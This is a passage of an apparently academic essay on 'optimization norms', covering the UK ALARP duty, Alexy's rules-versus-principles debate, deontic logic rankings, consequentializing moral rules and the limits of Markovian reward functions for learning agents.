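British safety law has a duty closer to "emit as little as you can". It requires employers to reduce many risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The standard definition comes from a Court of Appeal case, Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), according to *ALARP "at a glance"* by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The case concerned whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a mine road. The court held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a measure only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

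According to HSE, spending £1 million to save five members of staff from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. Between these extremes, the test is weighted towards safety, so an employer may have to adopt a measure that costs more than the harm it prevents, which an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not justify.

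When several measures pass this test, HSE's principles for its inspectors call for the option, or combination of options, that leaves the lowest risk. Inspectors cannot accept a less protective option just because it is much cheaper. In the formal test, risk is the task measure, and gross disproportion determines what belongs in the option set.

For example, suppose a factory has a dangerous machine and has put a money value on the harm that each safety measure would prevent.

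| Measure | Cost | Value of harm prevented | Cost divided by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | £50,000 | £60,000 | 0.8 |
| Guard with automatic cut-out | £150,000 | £80,000 | 1.9 |
| New machine | £1,000,000 | £90,000 | 11.1 |

Suppose also that a court would regard a cost of more than three times the value as grossly disproportionate. That figure is invented, since HSE has no formula and thinks the multiple should rise with the size of the risk. The new machine then drops out of the option set, and the factory has to fit the guard with the cut-out. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would have chosen the plain guard, the only measure worth more than it costs.

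The answer depends on the starting point for comparison, which HSE normally takes to be the present situation. If the factory already had the plain guard, adding the cut-out would cost another £100,000 and prevent only another £20,000 of harm. The cost would be five times the value, so on these figures the factory could leave the cut-out out. An employer could therefore narrow its set of options by taking a partial measure first. HSE accepts a similar result for existing plant, which may remain riskier than new plant because improvements can cost more to add later. For an installation that is still being built, HSE instead starts the comparison from an option already known to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice.

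Other parts of the principles make it harder for an employer to shrink the option set. HSE ignores an employer's ability to pay, so a firm that had spent its safety budget elsewhere would have the same duty as before. HSE also judges a submitted design using its own knowledge of good practice and of other possible designs, so an employer cannot use ignorance of a safer design as an excuse. Closing down, however, is not usually one of the options. In the rare cases where a business could not achieve its essential purpose without a particular design, HSE would ask how to make that design safer rather than reject it outright.

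Inspectors probably make most of their judgements by comparing what the employer does with recognised good practice, which HSE settles in discussion with employers, unions and others. They seldom compare all the options from scratch. Relying on good practice turns an open-ended search into something closer to an ordinary rule, but only while the good practice stays up to date. HSE notes that even a practice universal in an industry may not be good enough, and that new technology can raise the standard. It also holds that a measure does not become compulsory just because a few employers have adopted it.

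HSE expects employers to deal with reasonably foreseeable hazards, and it accepts that some harm will occur even where risks are as low as reasonably practicable. An accident therefore does not by itself show that an employer broke the duty. Compliance depends on expected results, given the risks the employer could foresee when it chose its precautions.

The gross-disproportion test is in dispute. *A proportionate approach to health and safety risk*, by the British law firm Burges Salmon, quotes a judgment in Baker v Quantum (2011) that called the test an "unjustified gloss" on the statute. In 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation proposed asking instead whether a measure is proportionate. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers said they would define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry and intended to finalise any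 changes before the end of 2026. A definition could change what employers have to do without changing the instruction to minimize risk. If the factory's limit were one and a half times the value of the harm prevented, the plain guard would be the only measure left in the table, so fitting it would be enough.

### Who has to prove it

A prosecutor needs to identify only one better option to show that a choice fails the formal test, while the agent has to show that none of the alternatives was better. Under *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40* (1974), the accused has this harder task. An employer charged with failing to do what was reasonably practicable must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Where the duty is to use the best practicable means, the employer must prove that no better practicable means existed.

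In 1975 an MP asked the government to move this burden to the prosecution. Hansard (1975), the official report of Parliament, records that the minister Harold Walker refused, saying that defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty. This makes sense where the employer knows its own machines and costs far better than a prosecutor does. The rule also discourages deliberate ignorance, because an employer who never looked for alternatives will struggle to prove that there were none.

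Article 27 of MiFID II also makes firms produce evidence. A client can ask the firm to demonstrate that it followed its execution policy, while the regulator can ask it to demonstrate compliance with the whole article, including the requirement to list good enough venues. A client who learns only that the firm followed its policy does not know whether an unlisted venue would have been cheaper.

Ghose and Savarimuthu's carbon tribunal relies on a log of decisions, which an artificial agent could keep more easily than a company can. The log would have to record the options the agent rejected and how it scored them at the time, as well as its actions. Even a complete log would omit options the agent never generated, so a checker would still need some independent knowledge of what was possible, as HSE's inspectors have when they compare a design with others they have seen.

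## Whether an optimization norm is an ordinary obligation after all

The norm "emit as little as you can" may be an ordinary obligation with unusual content, because an agent either complies with it or doesn't. A haulage firm's plan either is the cleanest one it could have chosen or isn't, just as a driver is either within the speed limit or over it.

### The argument for the reduction

The argument has three premises:

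1. An agent complies with "minimize x" by choosing an option that no available option beats on x.
2. Any choice from a given option set either is such an option or is not.
3. A norm that each choice either satisfies or violates is a boolean norm.

"Minimize x" is therefore boolean. In deontic logic it is O(choose an x-optimal option), and an agent that chooses any other option violates it.

This contradicts Ghose and Savarimuthu, who write that optimization norms "do not admit boolean evaluation". But their own definitions of compliance support the argument, because an agent either meets the conditions for local and global compliance or doesn't. They even say their notion of compliance provides a "clear yardstick" for deciding whether an agent has violated an optimization norm.

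The paper gives a narrower reason for the claim. Two ordinary norms are inconsistent if no state of affairs satisfies both, but the paper points out that "satisfying" an objective has no meaning until someone lists the alternatives. A regulator therefore could not replace the norm with a fixed list of acceptable plans.

That is true, but compliance with many ordinary rules also depends on the circumstances. Whether driving at 50 km/h violates "keep to the posted limit" depends on the road. Compliance with "award the contract to the lowest bidder" even depends on the other bids, yet an official can plainly break that rule. Ghose and Savarimuthu's claim therefore holds for a plan judged in isolation, but not for a choice judged against its alternatives, and they define compliance by that comparison.

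Someone who holds that optimization norms are a different kind of norm could instead attack the second premise, because a vague measure such as "extent of consultation" can leave it unclear which option is best. But ordinary rules such as "drive carefully" are also vague, and we don't treat them as a different kind of norm for that reason.

### Rules and principles in law

Legal theorists have also argued, since about 1990, over whether optimization norms reduce to ordinary obligations. Their debate concerns the work of the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy, who built on Ronald Dworkin's 1967 distinction between rules and principles. As Alexy (2012) explains in *The Construction of Constitutional Rights*, a valid rule requires exactly what it demands, so people either comply with it or do not. A principle requires people to realize something to the greatest extent possible, given the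 facts and the rest of the law. Alexy therefore calls principles "optimization requirements", and he counts constitutional rights among them.

Alexy (2000), in *On the Structure of Legal Principles*, gives the example of a ban on goods that look like chocolate but are not. The ban would protect consumers from buying the goods by mistake, but it would restrict the freedom of the people who make and sell them. Requiring clear labels would protect consumers about as well and restrict trade less, so the ban is not allowed. It fails the compliance test because the option set contains a better option.

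Klaus Günther objected that principles are not a separate kind of norm, because a court can apply any norm either strictly or with regard to all the circumstances. Alexy replied that considering all the circumstances is different from optimizing. A judge who considers everything that bears on whether a driver was speeding must still answer yes or no. Optimizing requires a norm that people can fulfil to different degrees.

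Aulis Aarnio and Jan-Reinard Sieckmann made a more damaging objection. They accepted that Alexy's principles demand optimization, but argued that the duty to optimize is itself a rule by Alexy's own definition, because people can only fulfil it or fail to. "Either one does or one does not optimize," Aarnio wrote. When two values conflict, a court that reconciles them in any way but the best has not fulfilled the duty.

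Alexy conceded the point in 2000 but kept the distinction between rules and principles by separating commands to optimize from commands to be optimized. A command to optimize is a rule about what a court must do with principles. The principles themselves are commands to be optimized. Each expresses an "ideal ought", which is what ought to be the case before anyone considers what is possible. Alexy held that an ideal ought and the corresponding command to optimize imply each other, so he saw no harm in continuing to call principles optimization commands.

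Sieckmann argued instead that a principle requires that a norm be valid, that this requirement also be valid, and so on without end. A principle does not simply state a valid norm, because another principle may outweigh it. Alexy thought this only restated the problem that a principle is less than a definite obligation but more than a mere idea.

Wang argues in *Principles As Ideal Ought* that repeating the "ought" adds nothing. Wang assumes that the obligations of our world also hold in ideal worlds, so Op implies OOp, and that people in an ideal world fulfil the obligations that hold there, so OOp implies Op. The two formulas are then equivalent, and any longer string of O's reduces to one.

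### Poscher's criticism

The German legal scholar Ralf Poscher has argued with Alexy about principles for more than fifteen years. In *Resuscitation of a Phantom?*, Poscher (2020) divides the exchange into three rounds. By the first, Alexy had accepted that requirements to optimize are rules, and Poscher saw no use for a further kind of norm behind them. Alexy then defended the ideal ought as a command to be optimized. Poscher answered that people optimize states of affairs, not commands, so the norms Alexy had in mind were ordinary norms.

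The haulage firm's case supports Poscher, because the firm can vary how many tonnes of carbon it emits but not the order to minimize them. Zanghellini (2019) agrees with Poscher on this point in *Why rights are not optimisation requirements*. On Alexy's theory, a government with a good reason to suppress some kinds of online speech must use the least restrictive means rather than shut down the whole web. The government has to maximize speech in this case. Zanghellini thinks Alexy introduced commands to be optimized only to preserve the division between rules and principles.

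According to Poscher, Alexy admitted in 2017 that this criticism was justified, and he now proposes an "index theory" of principles. Wang reports that Alexy had already used an index in 2009. He wrote the ideal ought as Oᵢp and the requirement to optimize as O Opt Op, and claimed that the two were equivalent. In the second formula, the thing to be optimized is still a command, Op, which is what Poscher had objected to. If the two are equivalent, the index gives principles their own symbol but no content beyond the requirement to optimize.

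Alexy (2023), in *Giovanni Battista Ratti's Critique of Principles Theory*, still defends the distinction as one between a real and an ideal ought. The dispute matters outside legal theory because courts around the world balance rights against other interests. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, announcing a book of the two men's papers in *Now out* (2025), says that the legitimate limits of judicial power depend on the dispute.

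Poscher accepts that some legal principles may require optimization, while others, such as principles of equality, have a different content. But he objects to treating norms that require optimization as a fundamentally separate kind of norm. His argument also counts against Ghose and Savarimuthu's call for a new class of norms in "our ontology of norms", because an optimization norm can differ from a speed limit in what it requires and still be an obligation in the same sense.

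### Obligations as the best of a ranking

Logicians reached a similar position from the other direction, by using rankings to interpret ordinary obligations. In 1969 the Swedish philosopher Bengt Hansson proposed the reading of conditional obligation that solved the puzzle of the cottage fence. On this reading, O(p|q) is true when p holds in the best worlds where q holds. Pigozzi and van der Torre quote his description of the idea, which is to "make the best out of the sad circumstances". The condition q describes something that nobody can now change, so the logic considers only the remaining worlds, which work like an option set.

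Suppose the authorities replace the cottage rules with a single optimization norm, "spoil the view as little as possible". They score a cottage with no fence at 0, one with a white fence at 2, one with a green fence at 5 and one with a black fence at 9. The ranking then produces these obligations:

| What nobody can change | Remaining possibilities | Best | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No fence, white, green, black | No fence | O(no fence) |
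| There is a fence | White, green, black | White | O(white \| fence) |
| There is a fence and it cannot be white | Green, black | Green | O(green \| fence, not white) |

The ranking yields both of the original cottage rules, plus an obligation for an owner who cannot get white paint. Everything the new norm requires of the owner is an ordinary conditional obligation, as the reduction predicts.

Goble (2003), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, proved that standard deontic logic, with its single set of ideal worlds, is exactly the logic of rankings that meet three conditions. Every world is at least as good as itself, any two worlds are comparable, and if a is at least as good as b and b at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c. A ranking by tonnes of carbon meets all three, so Goble's result brings the two kinds of norm closer still.

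The condition in a conditional obligation has to be chosen carefully. For example, O(fence | fence) is true because every world that meets the condition has a fence. Wang repeats Hansson's answer that only worlds with fences are now being considered. This is harmless if the fence has to stay. But if the owner could take it down tomorrow, "no fence" still belongs in the option set, and the norm about the view requires the owner to remove the fence. An owner who treated the fence as fixed and only painted it white would be giving up an option in order to comply.

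"Best" can also mean either optimal or maximal, a distinction Parent draws in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*. An optimal world is at least as good as every other, while a maximal world has no other world better than it. The two differ when some worlds are not comparable, as with Ghose and Savarimuthu's degrees of compliance ⟨low, 0.7⟩ and ⟨medium, 0.55⟩. If an agent has only those two options, neither is optimal and both are maximal. The agent complies if no option is better than the one it chooses, so the compliance test uses maximality and the agent may choose either.

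Wang applies this logic to Alexy's principles. Suppose one principle protects any exercise of free speech and another denies protection to anything that violates privacy. The two are compatible in an ideal world, where no exercise of free speech violates privacy. If someone's speech does violate privacy, no ideal world is available, and a court must look for worlds that preserve as much of the ideal as possible. Some of these preserve the free speech principle and others the privacy principle. Balancing the principles means ranking these worlds, and the real ought is whatever holds in all the best ones. For Wang, the ideal ought is therefore an ordinary obligation about an ideal situation, and the real ought is a conditional obligation.

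Wang also agrees with Alexy that a ranking that settled every case in advance would turn the principles into a system of rules. By that standard, "emit as little as you can" is more like a rule than one of Alexy's principles. Once the regulator has decided how to measure emissions, the tonnes emitted determine how any set of plans ranks before the firm has to choose from it, whereas "consult widely" leaves much more for a judge to settle.

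### When the agent does not control the outcome

The best-world reading assumes that the agent can bring about the best world, but usually an agent can only choose an action and cannot control the outcome. The philosopher John Horty addressed this in *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), using a logic of what agents bring about. Horty imagines an agent who can keep $5 or stake it on a gamble that pays $10 or nothing. In the best world, the agent gambles and wins, but it would be odd to conclude that the agent ought to gamble regardless of the odds.

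Horty instead derives obligations by comparing actions. One action dominates another if it does at least as well whatever others do, and better in at least one case. An action is optimal if no action dominates it. When an agent has a finite number of actions, it ought to see to it that p if every optimal action guarantees p. Neither gambling nor keeping the money dominates the other, so the agent has no obligation to do either.

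Horty's account is utilitarian in the sense that the value of outcomes determines what agents ought to do, and researchers have since built learning agents on it. It can also handle the haulage firm's problem with unreliable trains. Suppose the firm has three ways to send a load:

| Option | Emissions if the train runs | Emissions if the train breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | 1 tonne | 6 tonnes |
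| Modern lorry | 3 tonnes | 3 tonnes |
| Old diesel lorry | 6 tonnes | 6 tonnes |

Rail and the modern lorry both dominate the old diesel lorry, but neither dominates the other. On Horty's account, the firm therefore ought to avoid the old lorry but is not obliged to use rail. The best-world reading does oblige it to use rail, because the lowest figure in the table, 1 tonne, is for a train that runs.

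If the firm must minimize expected emissions, what it ought to do depends on how often trains break down. At the earlier rate of one in ten, it ought to use rail. If trains break down more than four times in ten, rail's expected emissions exceed 3 tonnes and the firm ought to use the modern lorry.

All three methods produce ordinary obligations from the same task measure, but the obligations differ. The norm "Emit as little as you can" does not specify a method, so a regulator has to decide how to rank actions with uncertain results before the norm reduces to a particular obligation.

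### What a single obligation leaves out

Even after the regulator has made that decision, O(choose an x-optimal option) contains less information than the ranking it came from. If the haulage firm can afford the plan that emits 80 tonnes, emitting 82 tonnes violates the obligation just as much as emitting 150. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* similarly notes that calling a world unacceptable does not express how bad it is, since it might rank just below the acceptable ones.

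A longer list of obligations can restore the ranking of outcomes. The firm ought to send 35 loads by rail, or 34 if it does not send 35, or 33 if it sends neither 35 nor 34, and so on down to none. These are contrary-to-duty obligations, like the rule about the white fence. But the list still omits how much worse each outcome is than the one above it. If the authorities had scored the white, green and black fences at 8, 8.5 and 9, the cottage owner would have had the same obligations as before, although a white fence would now be nearly as bad as a black one.

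The order also matters when there is no best option. At the junction with the ambulance, for example, a longer gap between the other vehicle's turns always lowers the average cost. If the designer has to let the other vehicle go at some fixed interval, every choice fails the compliance test, so an obligation to choose the optimal interval can't be met. The norm "keep the average cost as low as you can" still gives guidance, because letting the other vehicle go once in a thousand turns is better than once in a hundred.

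Goble's rankings allow for such cases because they do not need a best world. Under one common rule for such rankings, p is obligatory if it holds in some world and in every world at least as good as that one. The designer then has an obligation to let the other vehicle go no more than once in a hundred turns, another to let it go no more than once in a thousand, and so on for every number. The designer can meet any one of these obligations but cannot meet them all while ever letting the vehicle go. This reduction replaces one impossible obligation with an endless series of obligations, but the ranking is still a simpler guide.

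What an optimization norm requires also depends on the option set even after the reduction, though this does not make the reduction logically impossible. A regulator could in principle replace "emit as little as you can" with a separate rule for each set of plans that the haulage firm might face. With 36 plans, there are nearly 69 billion such sets. The regulator could instead list rules for only the 630 pairs of plans and derive the rest, but that amounts to writing down the ranking. The list would also not cover a new barge service, whereas the task measure can rank it as soon as someone estimates its emissions.

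This is a reason to regard the ranking as more basic than the obligation. The political philosopher David Wiens takes that view of moral principles in general, arguing that fundamental principles supply criteria for ranking possibilities, while what an agent ought to do depends on the options available to it. A ranking also need not require the best option. *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics*, by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, bases deontic logic on the principle that whatever is better than something permitted is itself permitted. Under this principle, if a regulator permitted the haulage firm to adopt a plan that emits 100 tonnes, every cleaner plan would be permitted too.

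The ranking matters most when norms conflict. Alexy compares a conflict between two school rules with a conflict between two principles. One school rule forbids pupils to leave the classroom before the signal, and the other tells them to leave if there is a fire alarm. The school resolves this by adding an exception to the ban. When a trial threatened to give the accused a stroke or heart attack, Germany's constitutional court instead had to weigh the right to life and bodily integrity against the state's duty to maintain a working system of criminal justice.

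The court gave priority to the accused's right where there was a clear and specific danger of death or serious injury, but the duty to hold trials could prevail in other circumstances. Alexy argues that only a theory of principles can explain why the norm that gives way is neither violated nor invalid, since it keeps its weight for the next case. That seems too strong, because a rule with an unwritten exception also remains valid when the exception applies. But to decide where to draw the exception, the court had to consider how much each side stood to lose, which it could not have learned from a yes-or-no verdict on each norm.

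Suppose the haulage firm has one norm to minimize emissions and another to minimize delivery time, with four plans available:

| Plan | Emissions | Delivery time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 tonnes | 10 days |
| B | 82 tonnes | 4 days |
| C | 150 tonnes | 3 days |
| D | 140 tonnes | 9 days |

If the norms are only obligations to choose the best option, one requires plan A and the other requires plan C. Plans B and D each violate both obligations, so the obligations give no reason to prefer B to D. Yet B is cleaner and faster than D, and many firms would also choose it over A and C, because it emits only 2 tonnes more than the cleanest plan and takes only one day longer than the fastest.

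## Whether every rule can be restated as an objective

A regulator can turn a speed limit into an objective by scoring each journey 1 if the driver keeps to the limit and 0 if not, then telling the driver to maximize the score. Drivers who obey the limit get the maximum score, and those who break it don't. The same method seems to work for any boolean norm, and one c-semiring has only two values, true and false. If the method always worked, classical norms would be a special case of optimization norms. That would support Ghose and Savarimuthu's view that an objective lies behind ordinary rules.

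The method fails when an agent cannot obey all its rules. Suppose a delivery robot may neither enter private gardens nor block the pavement, but has moved to a spot where it must do one or the other. Both options score 0, so they tie for the highest score, and the robot complies with the objective whichever it chooses, even though either choice violates the original rules. The regulator could demand a score of 1 instead of the highest available score, but that would only restate the original two rules.

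### Fallback duties as a ranking

Ghose and Savarimuthu write contrary-to-duty obligations as chains, using a notation from a formal language for contracts. The chain O₁ × O₂ × O₃ means that the first obligation holds, that the second holds if the agent fails the first, and that the third holds if the agent fails the second as well. For example, a supply contract might require the buyer to:

1. pay within 30 days
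2. failing that, pay within 60 days with 5% added
3. failing that, return the goods.

A valued optimization norm encodes such a chain if every state that satisfies an earlier step has a better preference value and a lower penalty than every state that satisfies a later one. Here, paying within 30 days could have a high value and a penalty of 0, paying late with the extra 5% a medium value and a penalty of 5, and returning the goods a low value and a penalty of 10.

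The steps must exclude one another for this to work. In the chain "return the book on time, failing that pay a fine", a borrower could return the book on time and pay a fine anyway. That state satisfies both steps, so its penalty would have to be lower than itself. The designer can avoid this by rewriting the second step as "return the book late and pay a fine".

The designer also has to evaluate states that the chain leaves out, such as keeping the goods and never paying. The definition does not require these states to rank last. In Ghose and Savarimuthu's example, the chain requires p and q, failing that q without p, and failing that neither p nor q. A state with p but not q satisfies none of the three steps, yet their norm penalizes it less than a state with neither, which satisfies the third step.

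These problems are easy to fix, but it is harder to preserve the difference between a fine and a price. Suppose a second supply contract lets the buyer either pay within 30 days or take 60 days' credit for an extra 5%. A buyer who pays on day 50 with the 5% has broken the first contract but kept the second. Yet the ranking of outcomes and the charges can be the same under both contracts, so the same valued optimization norm fits both.

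If the 5% is a price for credit, the buyer can reasonably pay late whenever keeping the cash longer is worth more than that, and owes nothing more after paying it. A fine leaves the buyer obliged to pay on time, so paying late is a breach that may entitle the supplier to end the contract.

The compliance test does not restore the distinction, because it gives the same result under both contracts. A buyer who could have paid within 30 days but pays on day 50 fails the test for passing over a better option. If the regulator drops the test and only collects penalties, both contracts let the buyer pay to be late. A designer could label each state as a violation or a permitted choice, but that would add a boolean norm to the ranking.

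### Whose littering counts

Ghose and Savarimuthu's procedure turns "do not litter" into "minimize the extent of littering". Suppose a park robot sees five picnickers about to leave their rubbish behind. It can stop them by dropping a paper notice on the grass, but the notice will become litter. Dropping it serves the objective, because one piece of litter is less than five, but violates the original ban.

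The philosopher Robert Nozick drew this distinction for rights in 1974. Brown (2011) explains in *Consequentialize This* that Nozick considered a "utilitarianism of rights", which would keep the structure of utilitarianism but minimize rights violations instead of maximizing happiness. You would then have to kill one innocent person if that stopped someone else from killing two. Nozick thought this missed the point of rights, which he saw as "side constraints" on pursuing any goal, including the goal of reducing violations.

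Samuel Scheffler used the term "agent-centred restrictions" for rules that forbid an act even when it would prevent more acts of the same kind, and he found them puzzling. If killing is so bad, it seems odd to forbid a killing that would result in the fewest killings overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives a milder case, in which Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Most people think he should keep his promise, although two broken promises are presumably worse than one.

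A designer could change the objective to "minimize your own littering". The robot would then keep its notice, since the picnickers' rubbish no longer counts. However, an agent can also trade its own violations against each other. If one lie today would prevent it from telling five next week, an agent minimizing its own lies would lie today, which a ban on lying forbids. To match the ban, the objective has to depend on the time as well as the agent, so that today the agent minimizes only today's lies.

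S. Andrew Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes restatements of this kind, in which value can vary with the agent and the time. An absolute ban on lying becomes, roughly, an instruction that each agent assign infinite disvalue to its own lies. If that disvalue is literally infinite, five lies are no worse than one, so an agent that has to lie at least once would have no reason to stop at one lie.

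### Restating moral theories as maximization

Philosophers call this kind of restatement "consequentializing", because it presents a moral theory as a form of consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Brown quotes James Dreier's 1993 recipe, which is to count whatever features of an action the theory considers relevant as part of the action's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, then a broken promise is a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, the agent compares actions first by how many promises they break, and considers other consequences only to break ties. This avoids the trouble with infinity, since one broken promise is still better than five.

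Douglas Portmore argued in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that the recipe works for any plausible theory. Brown disagrees. On Brown's definition, a theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one ranking of complete outcomes such that the theory always permits the top options in that ranking and no others. Brown proved that a theory meets this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

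- **Agent neutrality:** two agents choosing from the same outcomes may choose the same ones.
- **No moral dilemmas:** every choice includes at least one permitted option.
- **Dominance:** if x is permitted and y is forbidden in one choice, then y is forbidden in every choice that includes x.

The proof builds the ranking from choices between two options. An outcome x ranks at least as high as y if an agent may choose x when y is the only alternative. Because there are no dilemmas, any two outcomes are comparable. Dominance helps rule out cycles, and neutrality makes the ranking the same for everyone.

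A ban on littering violates the neutrality condition. Between an outcome in which only you litter and one in which only I do, the ban requires me to choose the first and you to choose the second, so no shared ranking can place the required outcome first for both of us. The trapped robot's rules violate the condition on dilemmas.

Defenders of restatement have replies to both points. Dreier considers theories with such dilemmas implausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Martin Peterson with another suggestion, a circular ranking in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each option then loses to another, so all three are forbidden. This gives the right verdicts, but no numerical measure can produce a circular ranking, so it would be a strange kind of objective.

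One can deal with neutrality by giving each agent its own ranking. Brown objects that many sets of rankings would then fit the same theory, because nobody has to choose between "I litter, from my point of view" and "you litter, from yours". There would be no single good that everyone ought to maximize. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* replies that even a neutral consequentialism can include these restrictions if agents assess outcomes in first-person terms, such as "I litter". The designer of a team of robots need not settle this, because each robot can have its own objective whether or not the objectives add up to a common good.

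Paul Hurley argues in *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) that the recipe fails even for standard theories such as Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics.

Even a perfect restatement would not show that the objective is more basic than the rule, because two theories can give the same verdict on every case and still differ on why an act is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that restatement also works in other directions. Kantians hold that right acts show proper respect for humanity. If we assume that an act shows this respect exactly when it maximizes pleasure, we get a Kantian theory with all the verdicts of utilitarianism.

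E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross thought consequentialists were mistaken to say that breaking a promise is wrong because broken promises are bad. In their view, a broken promise is bad only if breaking it is wrong. Their objection fits some of Ghose and Savarimuthu's examples better than others. A late payment harms the supplier whether or not any rule forbids it, so the invoice rule may well exist to reduce delay. But nobody would think of minimizing "lies told by me, today" without already accepting a ban on lying.

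Restating a rule as an objective can still be useful. The philosopher Seth Lazar does this to apply decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to moral rules. "Do not litter" does not settle whether a robot may carry an overfull sack that has a 2% chance of spilling. If the designer sets the penalty for a spill at 100 points, the expected penalty is 2 points, and the robot can compare that with the penalty for a second trip. But the designer has to choose the 100 points, because the rule does not specify a penalty.

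### The polite guest

A polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake violates the dominance condition. With slices x, y and z, from largest to smallest, the guest takes y when all three are on the plate but z when x is gone. No fixed ranking of the slices produces both choices, because the first requires y to rank above z and the second requires z to rank above y.

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) used cases like this to challenge the common assumption in economics that we can tell whether someone's choices are consistent by looking only at the choices. Sen argued that we must also refer to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In this example, the guest's choices look erratic unless we know the rule about the largest slice.

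One solution is to keep the rule as a constraint instead of restating it as an objective. The rule rules out the largest slice on each plate, and the guest takes the largest of the rest. The ranking of slices by size then stays fixed, and only the set of permissible slices changes. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) developed this kind of approach under the name "norm-conditional rationalizability".

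Ghose and Savarimuthu instead turn the rule into a second ranking, which places any state where the guest took a smaller slice above any state where the guest took the largest. This ranking takes priority over the guest's preference for more cake. It produces the right choices from both plates, but each state must now record both what was on the plate and what the guest took.

Once states record the available options, restating a rule as an objective is almost too easy, because any pattern of choices maximizes something. The objective can simply assign 1 to whatever the agent chooses from a particular plate and 0 to everything else on that plate. Even a guest who picked slices at random would maximize an objective of this kind. Ghose and Savarimuthu's version is more informative because the detail it adds, whether a slice was the largest, is one that polite people care about.

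They also propose a numerical version, which multiplies politeness and size by weights and adds the results. They write that the actual weights don't matter as long as politeness has the larger one. But suppose the slices have sizes 10, 6 and 3, and the weights are 1 for size and 2 for politeness, so a guest who avoids the largest slice earns a bonus of 2.

| Plate | Slice taken | Size | Bonus | Total |
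|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | x | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| x, y, z | y | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| x, y, z | z | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| y, z | y | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| y, z | z | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The guest takes the largest slice from each plate, although politeness has twice the weight of size. To be polite, the guest needs a bonus of more than 4 on the first plate and more than 3 on the second. In general, the bonus has to exceed the gap between the two largest slices on every plate the guest might be offered.

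Ghose and Savarimuthu's claim is correct if both measures run from 0 to 1. Extra cake can then add at most the weight on size, which is smaller than the bonus. They note that the two measures need comparable scales but omit the scaling to keep the example simple. The result depends on this scaling, which requires the designer to know the size of the largest possible slice. Lexicographic priority, in which the guest compares options on politeness first and uses size only to break ties, works for slices of any size.

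### What a reward can express

Designers of learning agents often cannot use lexicographic priority directly, because the usual reinforcement learning methods require the reward for each action to be a single number, or scalar. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied which tasks scalar rewards can express if they are also Markovian, meaning that they depend only on the current state and action. They ranked the agent's policies by expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

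Whether a reward can express a task depends on what counts as expressing it. If the reward only has to make one particular policy the best, a suitable reward always exists, provided the policy takes one fixed action in each state. Skalse and Abate use a stricter standard, under which the reward must rank all policies in the right order. They reason that training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the others matters too.

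Their first theorem concerns tasks that combine several rewards. If any single reward gives the right ranking of policies, then so does a weighted sum of the original rewards. A single reward therefore cannot express any of the following, apart from special cases in which the task becomes trivial:

- lexicographic priority
- judging a policy by its lowest score on any of the rewards
- counting how many thresholds a policy reaches
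- maximizing one reward while keeping another above a threshold.

A weighted sum cannot express lexicographic priority because it always sets an exchange rate between objectives. An agent can usually vary its behaviour by tiny amounts, for instance by being rude once in a million visits instead of never. Whatever the weights, some policy will lose a little politeness but gain enough cake to outweigh the loss.

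The result about thresholds limits the simple method of scoring 1 for obeying a norm and 0 for violating it. Suppose a norm caps a firm's expected emissions for the month at 100 tonnes. Whole policies are easy to score as 1 or 0, but no reward given action by action produces the same ranking. A penalty for each tonne, for example, would rank 60 tonnes above 80, though the cap treats them alike.

The second theorem concerns reshaping a single reward. If two rewards put every conceivable sequence of states and actions in the same order, and each step's reward counts for at least half as much as the one before, then one total is the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus or minus a fixed amount. This rules out the standard ways of making an agent cautious, so that it prefers a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. It also rules out a penalty that rises faster than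 the total amount of wrongdoing, as when a tenth offence is penalized more heavily than a first.

The theorem covers all conceivable sequences, including those that a particular environment makes impossible. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a designer can sometimes do better in a known environment. If the environment branches like a tree, so that each state reveals how the agent got there, the designer can reshape the total reward freely. But the designer has to know the environment in detail, and the reward may not work in another one.

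The third theorem comes closest to optimization norms, because it concerns what an agent could do as well as what it does. Skalse and Abate call these tasks modal. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state", which an agent can satisfy without ever returning. For any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way as the modal task. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the task depends only nominally on what the agent could do. To write a reward for the example, the designer would have to work out which states allow a return, and do so again whenever the environment changed.

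A reward of minus one point per tonne expresses the objective "emit as little as you can" in any environment, except that discounting gives later emissions less weight. This holds even though the objective seems to be a modal task, since compliance depends on what else the agent could have done. Measuring each policy's emissions against the lowest total the agent could have achieved subtracts the same number from every policy's total, so it doesn't change how the policies rank.

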